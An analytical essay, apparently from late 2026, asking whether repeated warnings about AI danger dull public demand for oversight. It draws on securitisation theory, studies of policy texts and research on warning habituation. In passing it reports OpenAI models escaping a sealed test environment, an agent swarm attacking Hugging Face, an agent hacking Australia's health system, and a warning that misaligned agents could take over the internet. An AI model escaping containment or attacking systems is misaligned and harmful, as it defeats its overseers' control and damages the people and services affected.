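# Does Treating AI as a Standing Danger Wear Down Public Demand for Oversight?

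## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and politicians have repeatedly told the public that artificial intelligence could kill enormous numbers of people, perhaps everyone. Threat framing means presenting a subject mainly as a danger that people must defend against, and it is persistent when it continues for years. Scholars of surveillance and emergency law have long worried that under persistent threat framing, people grow used to the warnings, and then to the special powers and surveillance that governments introduce in response, until hardly anyone asks who oversees those governments. Applied to AI, this would mean that the public becomes less vigilant the longer the warnings last.

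Events in September 2026 seem to conflict with that prediction. Early in the month, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Similar warnings had been in the news for more than three years, but none had drawn an audience that large. The claim may still be true, because people can pay attention to a warning without demanding oversight. Oversight here means independent checks, with the power to make corrections, on AI developers or on whoever does the monitoring. Testing the claim requires stating it precisely enough that evidence could show it to be false.

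### Who has called AI a danger

The idea that AI is dangerous predates the current wave of warnings. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a sceptical essay in Prospect by the science writer Philip Ball, cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies. The idea reached a mass audience in 2023. That March, Elon Musk and many people working in the field signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks.

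On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names. The same day, the Los Angeles Times questioned in the headline of its report, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

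Jan Leike then resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, saying "the world is in peril". In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts these episodes as forerunners of Coxon's.

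September was different partly because of who agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet (Amodei, 2026).

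President Trump answered two days later. NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that the country must not lose a technological race with China and that the only guardrail needed was a "strong and smart" president. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reports that he was a little less absolute in a phone call to the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, on stage at a conference, saying "we have to be careful".

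The warnings continued on 2 December 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that his statement had no legal effect, because only a president can formally declare a national emergency, and that his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence had not moved since September.

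The difference in who announces the danger is alone a reason for caution in applying the older claim about terrorism to AI. In the usual account of terrorism, the government announces the danger and gains the powers. Warnings about AI in the United States come mostly from company staff, company heads and an opposition senator, while the president denies the danger and warns instead of losing to China.

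### The causal chain

In *Emergency's Challenges*, the legal scholar Gross (2020) makes the original claim, arguing that emergency powers tend to perpetuate themselves under a continuous threat, whatever their makers intended. Legislatures repeatedly renew temporary laws, and sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless someone renews it, become "mere bumps" on the road to permanence. Meanwhile, a frightened public rallies behind the government and goes along with the growth of its powers or actively supports it. *Living in Surveillance Societies* (Murakami Wood and Webster, 2009) describes how practices that people would once have thought temporary or unacceptable become unremarkable after they are introduced, and may therefore go unchallenged.

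Jones (2026) makes a version of the claim about AI in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, from the campaign group Pull the Plug. He complains that AI companies advertise their products by exaggerating how dangerous they are, and that journalists repeat the exaggeration. As a result, he writes, citizens no longer know what to believe and grow suspicious.

Together, these arguments form a chain of seven steps. Each step yields a prediction that repeated surveys could refute if they put the same questions to the same population over years.

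| Step | What measurement should find if the step holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People with standing claim a grave danger | Warnings in news and speeches rise and stay frequent | Warnings come in short bursts with long silences between |
| 2. The public accepts the claim | Belief in the danger rises after warnings, most among those who heard them | Belief stays flat, or moves only after real incidents |
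| 3. The warnings continue and the response weakens | Each similar warning moves people less than the one before | Later warnings move people as much or more |
| 4. People accept monitoring they would once have refused | Support for monitoring rises and falls with perceived threat | Support has no relation to perceived threat |
| 5. The monitoring comes to seem ordinary | Objections fade with time, even with no new attack or proof of benefit | Objections hold steady, or grow as people learn more |
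| 6. Governments keep the powers | Powers outlive the danger that justified them | Legislatures or courts end them when the danger recedes |
| 7. Fewer people demand oversight | Demand falls after the earlier steps, most among people with the longest exposure | Demand holds or rises as warnings and monitoring accumulate |

Any of these steps can be false even if the steps before and after it are true. For example, people might accept cameras and stop noticing them but still want an inspector for the control room. Steps 4 and 5 would then be true and step 7 false. Evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the whole claim, which depends mostly on step 7.

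Gross and Jones disagree about step 3. Gross argues that official alerts after the attacks of 11 September 2001 kept fear vivid rather than numbing people, and that vivid fear made them overrate the danger and support stronger measures. Jones describes an audience that stops believing the warnings. A third possibility is habituation, in which repetition itself weakens people's response, whether or not they still believe the warning. Data could distinguish the three accounts. High fear with falling demand for oversight would fit Gross's, falling belief with falling demand would fit Jones's, and steady belief with a weakening response would suggest habituation. If fear and demand for oversight rose together year after year, that would count against all three.

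View counts for the resignation posts offer a first, very rough test of step 3. By Lichtenberg's figures, Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, Sharma's about 1 million in its first 48 hours, and Coxon's over 100 million within days. These counts do not show the steady decline that step 3 predicts. The drop from Leike's post to Sharma's might have suggested in spring 2026 that the public was tiring of such warnings, but Coxon's post, seven months after Sharma's, drew far more views than either. The evidence is weak because the counts cover different time spans and people of different prominence, and viewing a post is not the same as demanding oversight. Ball even suspects the opposite effect, that years of stories about intelligent machines have "groomed" the public to respond with awe.

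### Monitoring the public, monitoring developers, and checking the monitors

"More monitoring because of AI" can mean several things, and the claim reads differently for each.

One is monitoring of the public, such as by video cameras on British high streets. Murakami Wood and Webster found it remarkable that these cameras met so little opposition outside universities and that so many people wanted more of them, even though official and independent assessments repeatedly found that they did little to prevent crime. A rule requiring chatbot companies to report suspicious conversations to the police would be another example.

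To monitor developers, Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access that employees have. He compares these evaluators to bank supervisors who have desks inside the bank. They would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess systems in training. In a follow-up essay of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Their reports count as oversight only if someone independent of the company can act on them.

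Another kind of oversight covers whoever does the monitoring. For cameras, this could be an inspector with the right to enter the control room, look through the recordings and discipline the staff. Such oversight is needed, as Murakami Wood and Webster cite research in which male operators had compiled sexual images of women from the footage. For AI, the similar questions are who pays and picks the evaluators, and who checks a government agency that can see inside the companies.

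A sense of danger doesn't necessarily push all of these in the same direction. Terrorists hide among the public, so fear of terrorism leads to surveillance of the public. The danger that Coxon and Hubinger describe comes from a handful of companies, so people who fear it will first want those companies watched. An AI warning may well increase demand for oversight of developers at first, which is the reverse of step 7. The older claim could still hold for the monitors, if people relieved to see evaluators or agencies at work stop asking how those bodies behave. A survey question about whether "AI needs more monitoring" would not show whom people want monitored.

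### Erosion and justified relaxation

If demand for oversight falls, people could be losing vigilance, or they could be responding sensibly to a reduced danger. Villagers might stop watching a river because engineers have raised the flood bank, or because a siren has sounded every week for three years, even though the water is as high as ever. Telling these cases apart requires a measure of the danger that doesn't depend on the warnings.

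There is no agreed way to measure the danger from AI. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports widely differing estimates. Nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In a study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the probability of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. The dates differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, but also that the spread shows the forecasters are "clueless". If she is right, it is reasonable for the public to be unmoved by talk of extinction.

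Amodei interprets the same years in the opposite way. In a January 2026 essay reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that doom-laden talk peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language closer to religion than to science, and that talk of opportunity then displaced it. Yet the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". On his account, talk of danger faded as the danger grew, which is what erosion would look like. However, he runs a company with an interest in how people see its products. His later essay also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By that reasoning, the public was not making a great mistake if it lost interest in a pause in 2024.

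Falling public demand for oversight of those who monitor AI developers, while the monitors keep their powers, is much better evidence of erosion than falling concern about AI, because it depends less on how dangerous AI is. If AI turns out safer than feared, people have good reason to want less monitoring of developers, but not less checking of monitors who keep their powers. A smaller danger weakens the justification for exceptional measures, meaning powers or secrecy rules that people would refuse in ordinary times, so a clear-headed public would press harder to have them cut back.

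### Why a clean test is hard to come by

Warnings and real incidents arrive together. The employees' letter of July 2026 followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a sealed testing environment. One of the two reasons Amodei gave for writing in September was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech* reports that Sanders quoted Hinton and Hubinger on the fate of humanity and, in the same speech, cited a reported surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks on Britain and the hacking of Australia's health system by an OpenAI agent. If demand for oversight rises after a month like that, the speeches, the attacks, or both may have caused it. Repeated warnings might also be dulling people's response without any decline showing up in the totals,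 because each new incident revives alarm.

Other grievances also add to public concern about AI. Lichtenberg notes that American opinion turned against data centres, the large buildings that use a lot of power to run AI, in February and March 2026, and that this gave Coxon a more receptive audience than Hinton had found. He also raises the availability cascade, a process in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep expressing it. Cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so a surge of concern doesn't show whether the concern is warranted.

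The usual test would be a comparison with a similar country that had heard no warnings, but no such country exists. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included people from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and British politicians were calling for a treaty or a ban within days of Coxon's post. China's minister of state security published a warning the day before Trump's "hoax" remarks, although it was about foreign powers using AI to threaten social order. Countries differ in the kind and number of warnings they hear, but they also differ in so many other ways that comparing them is a poor test.

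Public demand for oversight is hard to measure with polls, because people can say they want it without doing anything about it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, argues that belief in the danger rose in September while behaviour did not change, and cites a London protest that drew about 300 people. But that protest took place in February, so it cannot show how people responded to the September warnings. Votes are a firmer measure. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Americans passed 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres in the November midterms. These votes show that people will act on AI, but not that they want independent checks on the companies using the data centres, since people can oppose a data centre simply because it may raise their electricity bills.

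Mass warnings about AI date only from 2023, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators started work in the autumn of 2026, too recently for anyone to know whether such monitoring will come to seem ordinary. Researchers can show a warning to some people and not others, which separates its effect from that of other events at the time, but this measures the effect of brief exposure, not years of headlines. Surveys that question the same people every year come closer to measuring that longer effect. They could show whether those who follow the warnings most closely are the first to lose interest in oversight, although such people are likely to differ from everyone else in other ways too.

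## How an issue comes to be treated as a security threat, and how far AI has been

In international relations, the theory of securitisation describes the start of the causal chain, where someone with standing declares an issue a matter of survival and a community accepts that it justifies measures outside normal politics. The theory came out of Copenhagen in the late 1980s, and its standard statement is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Later scholars revised it so heavily that whether AI has been securitised, and how that would affect public vigilance, depends on which version one uses.

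### A claim, an audience and an emergency

The theory uses the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language, meaning a statement that does something instead of describing something, such as making a promise or naming a ship. Wæver treats the word "security" this way in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

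In the 1998 version, a speaker first names something that must survive, traditionally the state. The speaker then argues that a threat to its survival must take priority over every other issue, because nothing else will matter if the state perishes. The speaker next calls for exceptional measures, and an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the speaker has only made a securitising move.

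The extinction statement of May 2023 had most of these parts. The speakers were researchers and company heads, the thing that had to survive was humanity, and the danger was extinction. But the signatories asked only that reducing the risk be a "global priority" and named no specific measure. It was also unclear whose agreement would count as success.

It is also unclear how much has to happen before an issue counts as securitised. Stritzel (2007) quotes Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, under which the speech act succeeds if it creates a shared understanding that makes it possible to "call for" urgent and exceptional measures. Under this definition, an issue can be securitised before a government has done anything. That kind of success is hard to observe, so some researchers look instead for a change in policy, which is a stricter test but one that an outsider can check.

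Wæver doubted that more security was always better. Calling pollution a security problem, for example, suggests an enemy to defend against and gives the state a leading role that may not suit the problem. Desecuritisation is the opposite process, in which an issue leaves emergency mode and returns to ordinary political bargaining.

### Who has to accept the claim

The 1998 book makes acceptance by an audience essential but explains little about it. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka describe how later scholars tried to explain it further. One difficulty is that there may be several audiences, which may disagree. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair won Parliament's formal agreement without winning over the British public, and Parliament's agreement was enough. The review therefore recommends identifying the "enabling audience", whose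 consent allows someone to act.

By this standard, the huge audience for Coxon's resignation post matters less than it seems to, because his readers could not pass a law or sign an order. A government can do nothing about a danger even when the public is thoroughly convinced of it, and can also act in the public's name without having convinced them.

Balzacq also gives more weight to context in his revision. He argues that whether a claim succeeds depends partly on things the speaker can't control, such as the type of meeting and the listeners' history and culture. Wæver conceded that arguments that are powerful in one period can sound absurd in another. This fits the suggestion that anger about data centres made Americans more receptive to Coxon's warning.

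*WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases* also criticises the 1998 book for confusingly treating securitisation both as an act completed by speaking and as a two-stage process of argument and then persuasion. It proposes instead that people can securitise an issue by chanting a vague phrase such as "weapons of mass destruction". If so, repeating "AI risk" for years could entrench the idea of a danger, whereas habituation would predict a weakening response. Both could happen to the same people, who might take the danger for granted and no longer react to it.

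### Security without a speech

Didier Bigo and other scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, moved attention from speeches to the daily work of security professionals such as police officers, border guards and intelligence officers. *‘Securitization’ revisited* recounts Bigo's argument that these professionals grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together and handled them all as security problems. Their authority rests on a claim to know the dangers better than outsiders do, so they don't need to frighten the public first.

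In this account, databases and ordinary laws play a large part in turning an issue into a security matter. Balzacq found that the European Union's systems for exchanging information on internal and external security helped to create a distinct field of security work, and that linking the databases extended that field's reach. Basaran, another scholar in this tradition, studied the waiting zones inside airports. Governments often set these up through very ordinary legislation, even though they look like an exceptional policy. She concluded that exceptional measures are a poor test of whether securitisation has happened.

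Olaf Corry's 2012 revision distinguishes threat-based from risk-based securitisation. Threat-based securitisation is about something that will do direct harm, often an enemy, whereas the risk-based kind is about conditions that could lead to harm, and treats them as lasting problems for precaution and routine regulation. Nobody can defeat such a risk, so no victory would end the precautions.

These accounts lead to different predictions. If the Copenhagen account is right, a leader should declare an emergency at a moment people can date, and others can dispute the declaration. Because the emergency began with a claim, withdrawing that claim later can restore normal politics. On the Paris and risk accounts, there is no such moment. Officials extend a database, add a reporting duty or renew a contract, and each change seems too small to fight over.

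The worry that people will stop asking who oversees those doing the monitoring fits the slow version better, but that version also weakens the case for blaming the warnings. If professionals can extend monitoring without persuading anyone, the public could stop noticing it without ever having been frightened or worn out by warnings. To show that warnings caused the loss of vigilance, researchers would need evidence that monitoring became ordinary faster, or with less complaint, where the warnings were heavier.

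### Threat and risk in American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for both kinds of language in 25 American texts: government documents, statements by scientific organisations and independent experts, and articles from CNN and the New York Times. They sorted what they read into three categories adapted from research on climate policy.

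| Category | What speakers claim | What the claim justifies | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitisation | Something will directly harm an object that must survive | Secrecy and unconstrained action | The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI |
| Risk-based securitisation | Certain conditions could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
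| Normal politics | People can manage the issue and bargain over it | Trade-offs with other goods | A 2024 State Department statement |

The researchers labelled passages with 30 topic codes and counted how often each code appeared. "Security" appeared most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Control" had 659, "militarisation" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

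They also counted which codes appeared together. The counts support the distinction between the two kinds of language, since talk of risk tended to go with talk of rules, while talk of threats was relatively more frequent around military matters. Overall, "risk" was about three times as common as "threat", but it was more than nine times as common alongside "regulation" (66 appearances to 7) and only about two and a half times as common alongside "militarisation" (27 to 11).

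The contrast is clearest between two official documents. In the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, "militarisation" made up 10.67% of codings and "regulation" 3.34%, and the report referred to China 696 times. In Biden's order, "militarisation" made up 1.60% and "regulation" 20.32%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes mainly from the institutions' jobs, since a commission on national security will naturally look for rivals. They also suggest that the party in power matters, because most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term, but they call this evidence inconclusive. With so few texts, it is hard to separate the effect of the institution from that of the president or the year.

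Most scientific texts treated humanity as the thing that must survive. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, warned of catastrophic risk but called for research and international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify these statements as risk-based, but they classify the one-sentence extinction statement as threat-based because it compared AI with nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an investment firm, presented the United States, rather than humanity, as the threatened party and China as the rival in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness".

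These counts can't show how common security language is in American writing about AI. The researchers picked government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" was bound to appear often. The selection also ended in 2024, before the alarm of 2026. Above all, the study measured what speakers wrote, not whether any audience agreed, so while it is good evidence of securitising moves, it offers almost no evidence that they succeeded.

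### The same words in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied how officials later turn general alarm into rules. They collected American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and used a computer to record which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. They scored each pair by comparing how often the two terms appeared together with how often they would be expected to by chance. For terms *x* and *y*, the score is log[*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] divided by −log *p*(*x*,*y*), where *p* is the share of 15-word stretches that contain the term or the pair. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means the terms never appear apart.

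The closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" in the European texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383), where "reliability" came second. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three powers use the same vocabulary to govern different things. In their view, the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a technical system to tune, and China as an information service to keep in line with social order.

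There is very little evidence for the claim about what "safety" means to the American government. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 of the overlapping 15-word stretches. A single use of a word falls into 15 successive stretches, so each word seems to occur only once. The European finding has much more support, since "health" appears in 975 stretches. Guo and Zhang also acknowledge that policy texts show how governments intend to govern, not what officials do from day to day.

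A second measure, which tracks how strongly a term connects to other well-connected terms, better shows what governing AI has involved. The leading European terms were "conformity assessment", a check that a product meets the rules, and "notified body", an organisation that carries out such checks. The leading American terms were areas of application such as education, employment and finance. The leading Chinese terms concerned generated content and its labelling. These are administrative terms, and they fit Corry's account much better than they fit an emergency.

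Guo and Zhang assume that the major powers have securitised AI, and ask why their rules still differ. Their results could equally suggest that officials took up a topic others had described in alarming terms and regulated it much as they regulate other things.

Routine also means something different when officials are inspecting companies rather than members of the public. Few air passengers think about aircraft inspections, but that doesn't make the inspections weak. If checks on AI developers came to draw as little attention, the public would lose nothing as long as someone independent still checked the inspectors.

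### AI as a tool of security

The texts discussed so far present AI as the danger, or as a prize that a rival might win. AI can also be the means of protection, in which case it is used to monitor the public.

In 2021, two United Nations bodies that work on counterterrorism and crime published a pair of reports that joined these roles. *Algorithms and Terrorism* considered how terrorists might use AI. It acknowledged finding no terrorist group that used AI directly to improve an attack, but called it prudent to assume that such groups knew about the technology. Of 27 experts asked how likely malicious use was, 44% chose "very likely", 56% "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely". Experts also rated the plausibility of three fictional attacks, including one by a swarm of drones, and the scores ranged from 2.8 to 3.8 out of 5.

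The second report proposed AI as part of the answer, saying that counterterrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia could use it to predict terrorist activity, identify signs of radicalisation and remove material from the internet. The report raised concerns about privacy and discrimination, and expressed doubt that algorithms could predict what an individual would do, but it presented these mostly as difficulties for the authorities to overcome.

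It was reasonable to prepare for attacks that had not yet happened. But the scores recorded what a small group of invited specialists expected, and expressing those expectations as numbers can make guesses look like measurements. The argument also doesn't treat a lack of attacks as a reason to relax, and it is hard to say what would be one. It closely resembles the Paris School's account, in which professionals define a danger and then offer the tools for managing it.

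Seloom (2025), in *Securitising AI*, describes a similar pattern in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, based on national AI strategies, surveillance systems and the policing of very large public events. In his account, governments there use AI as a symbol of modernisation to make their rule look legitimate. They also use it for control, through predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by physical characteristics. One result is that exceptional measures become part of everyday administration. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* adds that these states have adopted ethical frameworks for AI but exempted security uses from the rules on responsible use.

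The Gulf is the clearest case among these studies of exceptional monitoring becoming ordinary, but it is much weaker evidence that warnings dull public vigilance. The governments promoted AI more as progress than as a danger. People in these monarchies also have little freedom to object, so their silence could mean approval, fear or resignation. Most research on securitisation concerns democracies, where refusal is easier to see.

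### Has anyone securitised AI?

The answer depends on which claim about AI is meant, who accepted it and what they then did.

The first claim is that AI could kill everyone. Many researchers accept it, as do some senior people at AI companies and Senator Sanders. The American government, the audience that could authorise exceptional measures, has not accepted it, as Trump's "hoax" remarks and Sanders' stalled bill show. The claim therefore remains a securitising move, though speakers have repeated it many times. They may have moral support without formal support, which is roughly the reverse of Blair's position in 2003.

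The claim that America must not lose the AI race to China has been much more successful. In its 2024 report, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Since 2022, under presidents of both parties, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds. These controls are the best candidate for an exceptional measure, although officials impose them through ordinary export law, and they are evidence that Washington has securitised the contest over AI. The race framing presents the danger as a rival state with better AI, so it gives officials no particular reason to watch American developers.

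Another claim is that AI creates risks that governments should manage. The EU accepted this in its AI Act, as did Biden in his order, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the order as securitisation because it treated AI as more serious than other risks and linked it to national security. But they themselves point out that drug makers and airlines face similar duties without anyone having declared an emergency. Under such a broad definition, much ordinary safety regulation would qualify too. It seems more accurate to describe these rules as normal politics with some security language attached.

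Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify measures that would go further. A government that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above a given level of capability would probably have to securitise AI first. The most extreme measure they identify is mass surveillance to detect and prevent the development of technologies with destructive capabilities, a possibility they take from a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom. This would connect fear of AI itself to monitoring of the public. Nobody has yet gone that far in response to the extinction warnings. People have therefore had little exceptional monitoring of this kind to get used to, and any evidence about how they would respond has to come from other dangers, especially terrorism.

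### The nation and humanity

Part of the difficulty is choosing what must survive. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver argued that the concept of security belonged to the state and that there was no tradition of thinking about it in other terms. In 2009 he and Buzan relaxed this by introducing macrosecuritisation, in which what must survive is humanity or another global whole, and one large danger organises many smaller ones. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that Buzan and Wæver still expected states to last longer than humanity in this role, because a state has a clear rival and rivalry strengthens its sense of identity.

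In a 2023 doctoral thesis that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, Nathan Sears asked why earlier attempts to rally the world against threats to humanity had failed. He mainly blamed rivalry between great powers, which leads each to put its own power and security first. The security dilemma makes this worse. When one state acts to make itself safer, others can't tell whether it is preparing to defend or attack, so they take their own precautions and everyone ends up less safe (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). With AI, a country might build powerful systems only to avoid falling behind and still push its rivals to build faster. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider an extreme case, in which a state strikes another's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive lead.

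They also argue that national fear can sometimes protect everyone. A government that worries about terrorists might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. It might also force companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, which would keep them from criminals as well. They cite the precedent of biological weapons, which states first gave up for reasons of national security and only afterwards negotiated a treaty to ban. For AI, it matters a great deal whether governments fear the technology or a competitor who has it. Fear of the technology gives them a reason to inspect their own companies, but if they mainly fear a competitor, they have reasons to help those companies and keep their work secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the public to check the companies and the officials who deal with them.

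Macrosecuritisation also has no obvious audience. There is no world government to accept a claim on humanity's behalf, and *‘Securitization’ revisited* notes that Buzan and Wæver themselves nearly gave up on identifying the audiences that matter. In practice, several governments must each accept a warning about a threat to humanity, and in each case that warning competes with one about another country, as it did in Trump's response to the September alarm.

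### Whether the danger is real

A common objection is that the theory does not address whether a threat exists. Wæver deliberately set that question aside because he was interested in what people do by calling something a security matter. *‘Securitization’ revisited* opens with George W. Bush, who persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. Iraq had no such stockpiles, but a securitisation theorist would explain the persuasion in much the same way if it had. Likewise, the theory applies equally well to AI whether Hubinger or the sceptics are right about the odds of extinction.

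The theory's defenders can reply that how people come to believe in a danger is a separate question from whether the belief is justified, and that a theory can answer the first and leave the second to engineers. That is fair as long as the theorists only describe how such beliefs form, but many also give advice, usually to be wary of emergencies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that governments should manage AI through conventional policy, because emergency thinking can concentrate power and prolong a sense of crisis. They concede that the risk-based approach has its own drawback, a diffuse and permanent feeling of insecurity that people come to accept as normal.

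Whether their advice is good depends on facts the theory leaves out. If AI agents could take over the internet within a year, as Amodei warned in September 2026, ordinary legislation would probably arrive too late. If the danger is remote, exceptional powers would create a risk of abuse for little benefit. Those facts also matter if the public stops treating AI as an emergency. A securitisation theorist might call that desecuritisation and welcome it, while others would see a loss of vigilance.

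## Whether people stop responding to repeated warnings

The public could stop reacting to warnings about AI for several reasons. People may have heard the warnings so often that they barely notice them, or they may have decided that whoever gives them is unreliable. They may also believe the warnings and find them so distressing that they avoid the subject. A count of protesters or letters to Congress would look much the same in each case.

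More than one of these can happen to the same person. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Becker, a resident, no longer trusts the siren but is as afraid of it as ever. She says that if it had sounded again that day, she would have felt a rush of panic but waited to find out whether the danger was real. She also leaves town every Wednesday, when the siren is tested.

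### How to tell the causes apart

Habituation is a weakening of response caused by repetition itself. The usual explanation is that people form a mental model of something they have encountered and unconsciously respond less when they encounter it again and it matches the model. Two tests help identify habituation. The response should recover at least partly after a pause, because the mental model fades, and it should return when the stimulus changes, because the new version no longer matches. If people were just tired, changing the stimulus would not restore the response, because tired people respond weakly to new things too.

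Discounting is a judgement about the source. Someone who has heard many false alarms concludes that the next one is probably false too, which may be sensible. If discounting is why people stop responding, they should lose interest fastest where the warnings have been wrong most often. A day without warnings or a new alert sound should make little difference.

People who avoid a warning still find it frightening. They change the channel or leave town because the fear is unpleasant and seems useless to them. Unlike habituation, avoidance should be strongest among the most frightened, and it should ease when people can do something useful about the danger.

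### How much a failed warning should change belief

Suppose a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Harm follows within a year in 40% of a reliable warner's warnings and in 10% of an unreliable one's. A year without harm therefore follows 60% of the reliable warner's warnings and 90% of the unreliable one's. If three separate warnings pass without harm, the probability that the warner is reliable is

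(0.5 × 0.6³) / (0.5 × 0.6³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) ≈ 0.23.

The listener's belief that the warner is reliable falls from 50% to 40% after the first warning, to 31% after the second and to 23% after the third. The listener has good reason to trust the warner less, but would be wrong to ignore the next warning. The chance that harm follows it has fallen only from 25% to 17%, because even unreliable warners are sometimes right.

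Most warnings about AI and extinction are different because they give no date. Suppose the harm has a 2% chance of happening each year if the warner is reliable and a 0.5% chance if the warner is unreliable. After three years without the harm, confidence that the warner is reliable falls only from 50% to 49%. Repeating the warning doesn't change this, because three speeches about the same distant danger are not three failed predictions.

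Even a warning with a date can be almost impossible to test if the probability is low. Hubinger, for example, estimates a chance above 10% of human extinction within a decade. Someone evenly split between a 10% risk and no risk should, after ten years without extinction, still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance of being right. Listeners therefore have little reason to discount such warnings just because nothing has happened yet, but they also have no record of successful predictions as a reason to trust the people making them.

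### Warnings on screens

The best direct evidence of habituation to warnings comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes, testing each person at the same time each day for five days. Every day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 20 security warnings that each appeared four times unchanged and 20 that each appeared four times with a different look, such as a red background or a jiggling motion.

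Participants' eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in brain areas that process images also fell as the warnings recurred. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed. The results therefore passed both tests for habituation. To rule out tiredness, the researchers also compared repeated images with new ones. In another brain-imaging study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in the visual response after only the second exposure.

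People may look less carefully at a warning and still heed it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that demanded one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. On average, the students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day. The share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and from 87% to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

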